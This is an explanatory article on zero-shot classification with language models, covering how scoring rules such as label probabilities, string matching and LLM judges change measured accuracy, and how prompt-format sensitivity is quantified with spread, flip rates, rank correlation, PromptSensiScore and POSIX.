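# Zero-shot classification as a test setting and its effect on the measured robustness of language models

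## Zero-shot classification and what its accuracy score means

In zero-shot classification, a language model sorts texts into classes without being given any solved examples of the task. A user gives the model a film review, perhaps with an instruction to decide whether it is positive or negative, and takes the class from the model's output. Researchers also use this setup as a test, running hundreds or thousands of labelled texts through a model and reporting the percentage it classified correctly. This percentage often changes when they alter a detail of the prompt that should not matter, such as a separator or the spacing, and researchers disagree about how much such changes should count against the model.

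Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write, it picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats. The probability of a whole text s₁ … sₙ is the product p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁), in the notation of *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2. Training adjusts the model's weights, its numerical parameters, so that it assigns a high probability to real text.

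A prompt is the text that a user supplies and the model continues. To test many items, researchers write a template, a fixed text with a slot, and insert each item into the slot. A base model is trained only to predict the next token, so it continues a prompt in a way that resembles its training text. An instruction-tuned model is also trained on instructions paired with suitable responses, and it usually follows instructions. Either can serve as a classifier once the researcher has decided which continuations stand for which class.

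### One review in three settings

Take the review "The plot drags, but the two leads make it worth the evening." As a zero-shot prompt it might look like this:

```
Decide whether the review is positive or negative.
Review: The plot drags, but the two leads make it worth the evening.
Sentiment:
```

A few-shot prompt places a small number of solved examples before the item:

```
Decide whether the review is positive or negative.
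Review: A lazy sequel with nothing new to offer.
Sentiment: negative
Review: Warm, funny and beautifully shot.
Sentiment: positive
Review: The plot drags, but the two leads make it worth the evening.
Sentiment:
```

To fine-tune a classifier, a developer would store the same review as a training item containing the text and a class number, such as 1 for positive. The item doesn't need an instruction. The developer trains the model on many such items until its outputs match the class numbers, then tests it on reviews it has not seen.

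*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, ranks these settings by how much task-specific data they use. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights and typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Few-shot testing leaves the weights unchanged and puts the examples in the prompt. GPT-3 was given as many as fitted into 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100. One-shot testing allows one example, and zero-shot testing allows none.

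The settings also differ in what information they give the model about the task. The zero-shot prompt above provides the name of the task and the two permitted answers. Everything else has to come from the model's earlier training, including what people usually mean by a positive review and how to classify a mixed one. The two solved examples in the few-shot prompt also show that the answer is a single lower-case word directly after "Sentiment:", but they show very little about mixed reviews because both are clear cases. A large set of training items would show how the annotators labelled mixed reviews and how common each class is.

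Brown and colleagues conceded that leaving out examples can make a test "unfairly hard". They gave the example of a person asked to make a table of world records for the 200-metre dash without being shown which columns it should have. GPT-3 faced a similar problem on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in a zero-shot prompt shows that the next word should end the sentence, so the model also gives probability to words that would continue it. GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot and 86.4% when the prompt included several solved fill-in-the-blank examples. With only one such example it scored 72.5%, below the zero-shot figure, perhaps because a single example does not establish the pattern. The layout of the prompt changed along with the number of examples, so the ten-point gain cannot be attributed to the examples alone.

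A zero-shot prompt may contain even less than the one above. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) collected templates from earlier sensitivity studies that place an unfinished sentence, such as "All in all, the film was", after the review. Such a prompt is underspecified because it contains neither the task nor the permitted answers. The sentence could end with "positive", but also with "great", "too long" or "shot in Prague", and the models in their experiments often went on describing the film. Brown and colleagues' definition of zero-shot included an instruction, but later authors apply the term to prompts with and without one, so two zero-shot scores may come from tests that gave the model very different amounts of information.

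### How the term came to describe the prompt

Zero-shot classification is older than the language models now mostly used for it. Chang, Ratinov and colleagues (2008), in *Importance of Semantic Representation*, pointed out that people can sort posts from internet discussion groups into named categories without any training, because they know what the names mean. They called the automatic version "dataless classification". Their program represented each post and each class name as a weighted list of Wikipedia articles, then assigned the post to the class with the closest list. It averaged 85.29% on ten two-way problems, while a conventional classifier scored 71.71% when trained on ten labelled posts and 92.41% when trained on a hundred. Chang and colleagues noted that good label names were essential to the method, and they expanded "mac" to "macintosh apple" and "os" to "operating system"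 before they began.

The phrase "zero-shot learning" appeared in 2009, modelled on "one-shot learning" in computer vision. "Zero" referred to the number of training examples from the classes being tested. For example, a system trained to recognise horses but not zebras might have to identify a zebra using a description of a striped horse.

GPT-2 shifted the emphasis from unseen classes to unseen tasks. Radford and colleagues argued that a general system should estimate p(output | input, task), rather than only p(output | input) as a single-task system does, and that ordinary language can specify both the task and the input. They called the setting zero-shot because they did not change the model's parameters or architecture for the task. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the model, used the term to mean that GPT-2 had not trained on data specific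 to any of the test tasks. OpenAI also wrote that the 40 gigabytes of web text used to train GPT-2 contained "naturally occurring demonstrations of many tasks". Radford and colleagues gave examples, including English sentences that quote a French phrase and then translate it, so GPT-2 had trained on some translations, though not on a translation dataset.

Brown and colleagues redefined "zero", "one" and "few" as the number of demonstrations that the model receives in its prompt at test time. They intended the terms to leave open whether a model learns a task during the test or recognises a pattern from its training. Textbooks adopted the convention, and *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) distinguishes the three settings only by the number of input-output examples in the prompt.

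Instruction tuning then further weakened the link between the term "zero-shot" and what a model had been trained on. In 2021, Google's FLAN project and the BigScience collaboration's T0 project trained language models on many existing datasets rewritten as instructions, then tested them zero-shot on types of task held out of that training. In those experiments, "zero-shot" still meant that the models had not been instruction-tuned on those types of task, because the developers knew which ones they had excluded. Researchers who download an instruction-tuned model today usually have no list of the tasks excluded from its training.

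"Zero-shot" now describes the prompt, and it does not guarantee that the task, or even the test items, were absent from training. Brown and colleagues tried to remove benchmark texts from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some overlaps in place, and retraining would have cost too much. Pecher and colleagues warn that the instruction-tuned models in their own study may have been trained on the datasets used to test them.

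### What an accuracy figure refers to

Accuracy is the share of test items that a model classifies correctly. It means little without a baseline. One baseline is the chance level, the expected accuracy of uniform random guessing. With k classes this is 1/k, or 50% for positive versus negative and 25% for a question with four options. Another is the majority-class level, the accuracy of a program that ignores the text and always gives the most common class. If 900 of 1,000 comments are harmless, that program scores 90% and random guessing scores about 50%, so a model that scores 88% has shown little skill by this measure.

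Constant answering occurs in published results. Pecher and colleagues tested models on SST-2, a set of film review sentences with two classes. Meta's base model LLaMA-3.2-3B scored 50.92% in one configuration, and the instruction-tuned LLaMA-2-13B scored 49.08% in another. Neither score varied across ten templates, and the two add up to exactly 100%, as we would expect if one model called every sentence positive and the other called every sentence negative.

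An accuracy figure also depends on the scoring rule, the procedure that converts the model's output into a class. For a model M, a template T, a scoring rule g and a set of labelled items D, accuracy is the share of pairs (x, y) in D for which g(M(T(x))) = y, where x is an item and y is its correct class. Changing any of the four can change the result. The table below gives figures from Pecher and colleagues, all for the base model LLaMA-3.1-8B on SST-2. Each cell holds the mean accuracy over ten templates, with the standard deviation between templates in brackets.

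| Templates | Rule: take the more probable label word | Rule: look for a label word in the written answer |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction, no permitted answers | 69.2% (7.3) | 4.1% (3.6) |
| Instruction and permitted answers | 85.4% (4.3) | 72.7% (21.3) |

LLaMA-3.1-8B's measured accuracy on sentiment classification ranges from 4% to 85%, depending on the rule used to score its answers. The lowest figure is far below chance, which is a floor only for rules that always assign a class. The rule behind the 4% figure instead counts an answer as wrong if it contains neither label word or both, so a response that discusses the film without using either word gets no credit, even if it implies the right sentiment.

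The dataset matters too, so a finding that one style of template is better may hold only for the dataset tested. An instruction raised this model's accuracy on SST-2 under both rules. But on AG News, a set of news texts with four topics, the base models did worse with the instruction templates than without them when the researchers compared the probabilities of the label words.

In 2019, Radford and colleagues found that the scoring rule affected GPT-2's accuracy on LAMBADA. The model scored 52.66%, and most of its errors were words that could continue the sentence but not end it. When they added a filter that ruled out common function words, accuracy rose to 63.24% with the same weights. OpenAI's announcement listed only the higher figure. The filter added to the scoring rule roughly the same information that Brown and colleagues later added to the prompt through examples, so an uninformative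 prompt is not always clearly distinct from a poor scoring rule.

### Four kinds of robustness

A robust model answers equally well when something irrelevant or unwelcome changes. Researchers use "robust" for at least four different properties, and a test of one is weak evidence about the others.

- Robustness to format is stability when the researcher changes only the layout of the template. "Sentiment:" might become "SENTIMENT -", or a line break might become a space.
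- Robustness to wording is stability under a rephrased instruction with the same meaning, for instance "Classify the sentiment of this review" in place of "Decide whether the review is positive or negative".
- Robustness to unfamiliar inputs is the ability to keep classifying well when the items come from a different source: restaurant complaints in place of film reviews, or reviews full of recent slang.
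- Robustness to deliberately altered inputs is the ability to withstand items that someone has edited in order to cause an error, by misspelling a telling word or swapping in a rare synonym.

Researchers test the effect of format and wording by varying the template while keeping the items fixed. To test a model on unfamiliar or altered inputs, they vary the items and can keep the same template.

Zero-shot testing was initially known for robustness to unfamiliar items. Brown and colleagues worried that a model fine-tuned on one narrow dataset picks up spurious features, which predict the class only in that dataset, and so performs worse on other data than its score suggests. A zero-shot model has no narrow dataset to overfit, so they listed "potential for robustness" as an advantage of the setting. Later complaints that zero-shot classifiers are fragile mostly concern the template. Both assessments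 can be right about the same model, because omitting examples removes one source of error on unfamiliar items but leaves the template as the only description of the task.

There are three possible reasons why accuracy changes with the template. The model's classification of the review may depend on surface details, even though the prompt contains everything a competent reader would need. The prompt may leave the task or the form of the answer unclear, so that the model interprets it differently under each template. Or the model may classify the review the same way each time, but the scoring rule recovers that classification from one template's output and misses it in another's.

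These explanations predict different things. If the prompts lacked information, then stating the task and the permitted answers, or adding solved examples, should make accuracy vary less across templates. If the measurement was at fault, a better scoring rule should reduce the variation with the prompts unchanged. Variation that remains after both changes is the best evidence of a fragile model. Pecher and colleagues attribute a significant part of the reported sensitivity to underspecified prompts, but they found that instructions alone did not remove it. In their results for LLaMA-3.1-8B, accuracy measured from written answers still had a standard deviation of 21 points across ten templates, even though every prompt stated the task and both permitted answers. We can't tell from that figure alone whether the model's judgement changed between templates or only the form in which it wrote the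 answer.

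## How a model's output is turned into a class label

A scoring rule may compare the probabilities of the label words or of longer answers, search the text that the model writes for a label, or use a second model to label that text. Different rules can produce different labels for the same item.

In an invented example, a researcher takes the review "The plot drags, but the two leads make it worth the evening", which annotators marked as positive, and inserts it into a template that states neither the task nor the permitted answers. The label words are "negative" and "positive", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.006 and 0.004, respectively, as the first word after the prompt. When the researcher lets the model write, it produces "The film was a delight".

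### Comparing the label words

Label-probability scoring chooses the class c that maximises P(v(c) | T(x)), where T(x) is the template with the item x inserted and v(c) is the label word for class c. The researcher runs the model on the prompt once and compares the next-token probabilities of the label words. If the label word for "negative" has a probability of 0.006 and the label word for the other class has 0.004, the method returns "negative".

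The two label words together have 1% of the probability. The other 99% is on words such as "The", which the rule does not use. Rescaling the two values to add up to one gives 60% and 40%, which looks like a mild preference for "negative", although the model would hardly ever write either word here. A new separator that moved 0.002 of probability from "negative" to the other label word would reverse the class, even if the model still wrote the same sentence. Part of the gap may also come from label bias, a preference for one label word that is unrelated to the review.

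The rule always returns a class, needs only one step of computation per item, and works for base models that produce rambling text. But it requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often withhold. For this reason, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) had to leave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of the comparison of scoring rules in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, their audit of eight tests of cybersecurity knowledge on ten models.

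The rule also assumes that the reply begins with the answer. If a template requires replies of the form "I have chosen option B", a reply that follows it begins with "I", so the probability of "B" as the first word is a poor guide to the option the model would choose.

### Scoring a whole answer

Some labels are longer than one token. In that case the researcher can multiply the probabilities of the tokens a₁ … aₙ that make up the answer:

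P(a₁ … aₙ | T(x)) = P(a₁ | T(x)) × P(a₂ | T(x), a₁) × … × P(aₙ | T(x), a₁ … aₙ₋₁)

Every factor is at most one, so longer answers tend to lose. Suppose the researcher replaces the label words with "a bad film" and "a film well worth seeing", and the model gives their tokens these probabilities:

| Answer | Token probabilities | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| a bad film | 0.02, 0.05, 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.079 |
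| a film well worth seeing | 0.02, 0.2, 0.05, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.00006 | 0.143 |

The negative answer is about eight times as probable when the answers are compared by the product of their token probabilities. Length normalisation divides the logarithm of this product by the number of tokens, which is equivalent to comparing geometric means, and gives the positive answer the higher score. But it also favours answers with predictable endings. Once the model has produced "well worth", the word "seeing" is likely to follow whatever the review says, and this raises the average. With the original one-word labels, normalisation doesn't change the prediction, which is "negative".

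An answer can also score well because it is a common phrase or resembles other text in the prompt. *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* uses the term "choice sensitivity" for decisions that depend more on the answer options than on understanding the question. It proposes a score, Normalized Probability Shift by the Question, meant to isolate the question's effect.

### Searching the written answer

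String matching, unlike the rules above, requires the model to write an answer. The model generates text until it reaches a stopping point, and a program then searches that text for a label word. If the model writes "The film was a delight", the program returns no label because the sentence contains neither "positive" nor "negative".

The researcher must then decide what to do with unlabelled items. Counting them as errors gives the share of all items that the model answered correctly and in a recognisable form. Dropping them can produce misleading scores. In one of the tests that Berriche and colleagues audited, a model had to name the type of weakness behind a software vulnerability. The test's own program found a readable answer in only two of 1,000 responses from Gemma-4, an open model from Google, and both were correct. Gemma-4 scored 100% with unreadable answers dropped and 0.2% with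 them counted as wrong.

Programs also differ in how strictly they match. RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, comes with three matching rules and does not specify which one counts. Berriche and colleagues applied all three to the same stored answers:

| Model | Answer is exactly the right letter | Answer begins with the right letter | Pattern search finds the right letter |
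|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| Llama-3.3 | 61.3% | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| Primus-Merged | 0.3% | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-OSS | 0.1% | 0.1% | 25.5% |

Primus-Merged, a small model specialised in cybersecurity, often gave the correct letter and then continued in prose. Exact matching marked almost all of these answers wrong. The same outputs were scored under each matching rule, so the gap of nearly 80 points comes entirely from the choice of rule.

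Matching can also extract an answer the model did not give. In another test, Primus-Merged often repeated the list of options before discussing them, and the extraction program took the first letter it found, usually the "A" that began the list. A program that searches film reviews for "positive" would make a similar mistake with "hardly a positive experience".

Settings that control when the model stops writing affect the score just as much. The official RedSage-Bench program ends the response at the first line break. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning, which contains a line break, before it answers, so the program cut off every response before the answer and the score was 0.0%. Without that stopping rule, and with enough tokens to finish, Qwen3.6 scored 85.9%. In the SecEval test, the five-token limit on answers was below the minimum that GPT-5.4's host accepted. All 2,189 requests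 failed, but GPT-5.4 still received a score of 0.3% because the program found a few letters in the error messages that matched the correct answers.

The way answers are extracted from a model's responses can affect results even on multiple-choice tests, where the possible answers are fixed in advance. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) studied different extraction methods for these tests and found inconsistencies that can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about how well a model performs.

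### Having a second model read the answer

A judge is a language model that interprets another model's answer. The researcher can ask it which class the answer expresses, or supply the correct class and ask whether the answer matches. If the answer is "The film was a delight", a judge would normally return "positive", or "match" if the researcher supplied "positive" as the correct class.

| Scoring rule | What it examines | Class in the invented case |
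|---|---|---|
| Label probability | 0.006 for "negative", 0.004 for "positive" | negative |
| Whole-answer probability, one-word labels | the same two numbers | negative |
| String matching | the words of "The film was a delight" | no label |
| Judge | the meaning of "The film was a delight" | positive |

The judge's instructions also affect the result. Berriche and colleagues told their judge to copy the model's answer and not to "correct, infer, or improve" it. A judge following that instruction might well record no answer for "The film was a delight", because the model never named a class. A judge with looser instructions does some of the classification itself. That hardly matters with "delight", but if the model had written "Slow, with two fine leads", the judge would have to choose the class, which is the task the researcher was testing the first model on.

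Judges err more often on some kinds of answer than on others. Berriche and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as their judge, and it agreed with people on all 80 randomly chosen decisions, most of them on multiple-choice questions. On 120 deliberately difficult cases, it was right in 113. It sometimes credited an answer that the model had not committed to and sometimes missed one that was there. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reassessed the answers of the other nine models and reached the same verdict as GPT-5.4 in 99.6% of cases.

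Free-form answers are harder to judge. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, a judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. Another 10.8% were accepted by the raters but rejected by the judge, often because they were accurate but lacked detail. The remaining 0.9% were accepted by the judge but rejected by the raters. GPT-4o's accuracy was therefore 62.1% according to the judge and 72.0% according to the raters.

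### Testing whether the scoring rule causes the sensitivity

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, concluded from their tests that much of models' reported sensitivity to their prompts comes from the scoring rule.

The tests covered seven instruction-tuned models. Four were open models with seven to nine billion parameters (LLaMA-3.1, Qwen-2, Gemma-2 and Ministral), and three were commercial (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three of the six benchmarks were multiple-choice: ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA, which cover science, and GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level questions. The other three required free-form answers: NarrativeQA on stories, MATH on mathematics problems and SimpleQA on short factual questions.

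GPT-4o rephrased the original prompts to produce 12 templates for each benchmark. The multiple-choice templates differ in wording and format. Eight mark the options with letters and four with numbers, and five prescribe the form of the reply, such as "Option [choice]". None contains a solved example, so these tests were zero-shot. The NarrativeQA and SimpleQA templates contain no examples either. MATH was few-shot, and its examples changed along with the template.

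On the multiple-choice benchmarks, Hua and colleagues compared label-probability scoring with a judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, that read the models' written answers. Under label-probability scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, its mean accuracy was about 90% and the standard deviation was 0.5 percentage points. Under at least one template, Gemma-2's label probabilities were therefore no better than guessing among four options, although its written answers were about as accurate as under the other templates. Two of the other open models also had much larger standard deviations under label-probability scoring, but Qwen-2 did not.

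The ranking of the models also became more stable. Hua and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two templates rank the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and averaged it over all pairs of templates. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average rose from 0.30 with label probabilities to 0.92 with the judge. Replacing the judge with GPT-4o-mini hardly changed the accuracies on ARC-Challenge. In an additional test of two older models, using a judge reduced the standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0.141 to 0.018.

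The results for the same four models on the other multiple-choice benchmarks are less impressive:

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, label probability | Rank correlation, judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The judge's figure for GPQA Diamond is 0.90 with all seven models included. It is not comparable with the 0.15 from label-probability scoring, which could not include the commercial models. The choice of template still often changed the order of the four open models on the hardest questions.

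The comparison also changes both the output being scored and the method of scoring it. Label-probability scoring applies a fixed rule to the probabilities of the labels, while the judge reads only the written answer. Gemma-2's deviation may therefore have fallen because the judge was more lenient than a fixed rule, or because Gemma-2 could write its reply in the form each template called for. Applying string matching to the same written answers would have helped separate these explanations, but the multiple-choice comparison did not include it.

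The free-form benchmarks come closer to isolating the effect of the scoring method, because the fixed rule and the judge both score written answers. The fixed rule for NarrativeQA counts overlapping words and gives "Fifty years" half credit when the reference answer is "50 years", an obvious error that a judge can correct. On MATH, the fixed rule was a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, and it gave rank correlations of 0.96, the same as the judge. Hua and colleagues took this as evidence that a well-designed fixed rule can be stable too. But MATH was the only benchmark with solved examples in the prompt, and those examples may have helped by showing the models how to mark their final answers.

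For each benchmark, three students assessed one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. For 73% of questions, the answers were either all correct or all wrong. This share was 86% on ARC-Challenge, 80% on OpenbookQA and 52% on GPQA Diamond. On GPQA Diamond, the model therefore answered 24 of the 50 questions correctly under some templates and wrongly under others, although Hua and colleagues concluded that templates have "minimal impact" on correctness. Accuracy can stay the same despite such changes, because a model may lose one correct answer and gain another when the template changes.

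Identical correctness across 12 templates is a demanding standard, though. If each template independently had a 5% chance of changing whether the model answered a question correctly, only about 54% of questions would have the same result across all 12. The GPQA result is therefore compatible with each template having a fairly small effect. But the measure also counts a question as stable if the model always got it wrong, even if its wrong answers differed. The experiment supports the claim that label-probability scoring greatly exaggerated the swings in average accuracy for three of the four open models on ARC-Challenge, but it doesn't show that the models' individual answers were independent of the template.

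### No rule is steadiest everywhere

Other experiments found label-probability scoring steadier than written answers. Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, gave LLaMA-3.1-8B 1,800 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark and varied a sentence about the model's persona, such as "You are a migrant". The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 0.013 when they compared the probabilities of texts ending in each option letter, and 0.020 when they let the model write its answer. In Pecher and colleagues' results, the accuracy of the base version of the same model also varied far less across the instruction templates with label probabilities than with string matching.

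These findings can be reconciled with those of Hua and colleagues. In the persona experiment, every prompt instructed the model to answer with the letter alone and ended in "Answer:", so the letter's probability was measured at the position where the model was supposed to write it. Hua and colleagues' templates changed the option markers and the form of the reply, which can move the answer away from that position. The persona experiment also sampled the written answers with a little randomness, which may have made them vary more. Pecher and colleagues compared label probabilities with string matching, not with a judge, so their result isn't evidence against judges.

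The choice of scoring method can greatly change a single model's result. In the cybersecurity audit, Berriche and colleagues scored eight open models on the same RedSage-Bench questions by label probability and by a pattern search of written answers. Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by label probability and 45.7% by pattern search. Qwen3.6 scored higher by pattern search, at 85.9% compared with 59.2% by label probability. For each of the other six models, the two scores differed by about five points or less.

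Even for the same model, which rule gave the higher score depended on the test. On MMLU-CS, a set of 100 computer security questions, Qwen3.6 scored 80% by label probability and 57% by generation, whereas on RedSage-Bench it scored higher by generation. A single accuracy figure for Qwen3.6 could therefore be more than 20 points lower than the figure another common rule would give.

Berriche and colleagues also ran a standardised version of RedSage-Bench, with uniform generation settings and a judge. Gemma-4 and Qwen3.6 each averaged about 87% over the benchmark's five parts. The low figures of 45.7% and 59.2% therefore look like measurement failures, a different one for each model. A likely cause for Qwen3.6 is that label-probability scoring takes the answer letter at the point where the model would normally start reasoning.

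Berriche and colleagues' audit separated the effect of new answers from the effect of a new scorer, which Hua and colleagues' multiple-choice comparison could not do. They first changed the prompts and generation settings while using the same extraction program, then kept the new answers and replaced that program with the judge. On AthenaBench, a set of tasks on cyber threats, the new answers changed the models' ranking considerably (rank correlation 0.34), while the new scorer barely changed it (0.99). On MMLU-CS, both changed the ranking (0.25 and 0.20, respectively). Changing the answers had the larger effect on five of the eight benchmarks. A better scorer is therefore often only part of the remedy, because the answers it scores depend on the prompt and generation settings.

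### Why examples matter more under strict matching

A solved example that ends in "Sentiment: positive" shows the model what to write and where to write it. How much this raises the measured accuracy depends on how the researcher scores the answers. Suppose a model classifies 90% of reviews correctly whatever the prompt, but uses a label word in only 40% of its zero-shot answers. If correctness is unrelated to whether an answer contains a label word, string matching gives a score of 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%. If adding two examples raises the share of answers with a label word to 95%, the score rises to 85.5%, although the model classifies the reviews no better. A grader that interpreted every answer correctly would report 90% in both cases.

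Label-probability scoring lies between these cases. It assigns a label to every item, even when the model wouldn't have written a label word, so it benefits less from examples that teach the answer form. Examples can still make the comparison between labels more meaningful by moving probability from words such as "The" to the label words. A clear instruction has some of the same effect. In Pecher and colleagues' film-review results, the instruction templates helped LLaMA-3.1-8B far more under string matching than under label-probability scoring.

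*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. The prompts told the models to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, but common evaluation programs took the last number in the text as the answer. With that rule, few-shot prompts, which include solved examples, scored higher than zero-shot prompts. When Cheng and colleagues changed the program to read the boxed number, the zero-shot score rose above all the few-shot scores.

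They had corrected only the zero-shot score in that comparison, so it was not quite fair to the few-shot prompts. They then applied the corrected program to both settings and tried several ways of choosing eight examples. For recent, stronger models, the few-shot prompts mostly did no better than the zero-shot prompts.

Cheng and colleagues also blanked out parts of the examples to find out what the models were using. Under the original program, examples still helped when "xxx" replaced their questions and reasoning, as long as the phrase "So the answer is" remained. When that phrase was removed as well, accuracy fell to the zero-shot level. An earlier result in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) fits this account. Worked examples from a multiple-choice test of common sense substantially improved performance on multiple-choice arithmetic, but helped much less on arithmetic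 problems with a different type of answer.

The cybersecurity audit's comparison of prompt types also shows that scores depend on where the answer appears. In one AthenaBench task, models read a description of an attack and list the techniques used, and the extraction program reads only the last line. A model that named the right techniques in its reasoning but left them out of the last line got no credit. Berriche and colleagues put the same questions to each of the ten models with no examples, with four examples, and with an instruction to reason step by step. A model's best and worst scores differed by up to 40 points, with a median gap of 7. The audit reports only these gaps and not the score for each type of prompt, so readers cannot tell whether the examples helped. Each prompt also produced new answers, which may have differed in content as well as in layout.

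Examples can teach a model more than how to format its answers. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, older or weaker models such as LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3.2-1B improved markedly with examples even under the corrected program, possibly because they lacked reasoning patterns that newer models had learned in training. When a model gains from examples under strict matching, the accuracy figures alone do not separate better reasoning from better formatting. Rescoring the stored answers with a more tolerant rule would give an estimate, since any part of the gain that disappears came from formatting.

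## How sensitivity to prompt format is measured

A test of format sensitivity, run with a single model and scoring rule, gives a grid of results with a row for each template and a column for each item. In this invented grid for ten reviews, 1 marks a correct answer and 0 a wrong one:

| Template | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
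| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70% |

### Accuracy, flips and rankings

The spread is the highest accuracy minus the lowest. If accᵢ is the accuracy under template i and there are k templates, then

spread = max(acc₁ … accₖ) − min(acc₁ … accₖ)

which is 10 points in the grid. The standard deviation across templates uses every accuracy instead of only the two extremes:

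SD = √( Σᵢ (accᵢ − mean)² / (k − 1) )

This gives 5.8 points. Adding a template can widen the spread but never narrow it, so a spread over 10 templates is not comparable with a spread over 300. The standard deviation does not tend to grow as templates are added.

Templates A and B have the same accuracy, yet they differ in correctness on reviews 1, 2, 9 and 10. The flip rate counts these changes. If b items are correct only under one template, c items are correct only under the other, and there are n items in all, then

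flip rate = (b + c) / n

The flip rate is 40% between A and B and 10% between A and C. The difference in accuracy is |b − c| / n, so it can be zero while many items flip. Researchers can count changed answers instead of changes in correctness. The two counts are equal when there are two classes and the scoring rule always returns one of them. With four options, a model may switch from one wrong option to another, which changes its answer but not its correctness.

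Rank correlation applies when a researcher tests several models and wants to know whether the templates put them in the same order. Kendall's τ compares two templates. Without ties,

τ = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

where P is the number of model pairs that both templates put in the same order and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. If one template ranks four models 1-2-3-4 and another ranks them 2-1-3-4, five pairs agree and one does not, so τ is 0.67. Kendall's W extends the comparison to m templates ranking n models:

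W = 12 Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m² (n³ − n))

Rᵢ is the sum of the ranks that model i receives, and R̄ is the mean of these sums. W is 1 when every template ranks the models in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. With many templates, W almost equals the average rank correlation over all pairs of templates, so it is roughly comparable to the averages that Hua and colleagues reported. None of these figures changes if a template lowers every model's accuracy by 20 points, because the order stays the same.

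### PromptSensiScore and POSIX

In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure called PromptSensiScore. For each item, they average the absolute difference in score over all pairs of prompts, then average the results over all items. When answers are scored as right or wrong, PromptSensiScore equals the mean flip rate over all pairs, which is 33% for the grid above. For open-ended tasks, they use a judge's quality score between 0 and 1.

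An item answered correctly under c of k prompts contributes c(k − c) divided by the number of prompt pairs, k(k − 1)/2. With the 12 prompts that Zhuo and colleagues used, an item with one deviating answer contributes 11/66, or 0.17, and an item with an even split contributes 36/66, or 0.55. Both items would be equally unstable by the stricter count in Hua and colleagues' human check, which required the same correctness under all 12 templates.

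Zhuo and colleagues generally regard a score below 0.1 as high robustness. Accurate models reach this threshold more easily, because when a model's answer changes between two prompts, at least one of the answers must be wrong. The score therefore cannot exceed twice the average error rate, so a model with a mean accuracy above 95% always scores below 0.1. This limit partly explains why scores fell roughly linearly as accuracy rose on three of their four datasets. Their prompts also differed in wording, including assigned roles and emotional appeals, so the results mainly concern sensitivity to wording.

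Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, designed an index that does not require correct answers. Given N prompts x₁ … x_N with the same intent, they record the model's response yⱼ to each prompt xⱼ, then calculate how probable that response would have been after each of the other prompts:

ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) × | log( P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ) ) |

Lⱼ is the number of tokens in yⱼ. The POSIX index is the average of ψ over all items. Suppose a model answers "positive", a single token, under two templates, with probability 0.6 under one and 0.3 under the other. The flip rate is zero, but ψ is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. The index also rises when a model replaces one wrong answer with another. Computing the index requires the model's probabilities, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of prompts.

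Chatterjee and colleagues calculated the index for eight open models with seven or eight billion parameters. On zero-shot MMLU multiple-choice questions, the index ranged from 0.81 to 1.67 for template changes, 0.11 to 0.83 for paraphrasing, and 0.07 to 0.53 for spelling errors. On open-ended requests, paraphrasing had the largest effect for six of the eight models. Like PromptSensiScore, the index generally fell once the prompts contained a solved example.

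| Measure | Based on | Needs correct answers | Does not register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | accuracy under the best and worst templates | yes | flips that cancel out; all other templates |
| Standard deviation | accuracy under every template | yes | flips that cancel out |
| Rank correlation | order of the models by accuracy | yes | changes that affect all models equally |
| Flip rate (correctness), PromptSensiScore | correctness of each item | yes | a switch between wrong answers |
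| Flip rate (answers) | answer to each item | no | whether the change helps or harms |
| POSIX | probability of each answer | no | whether the change helps or harms |

### FormatSpread

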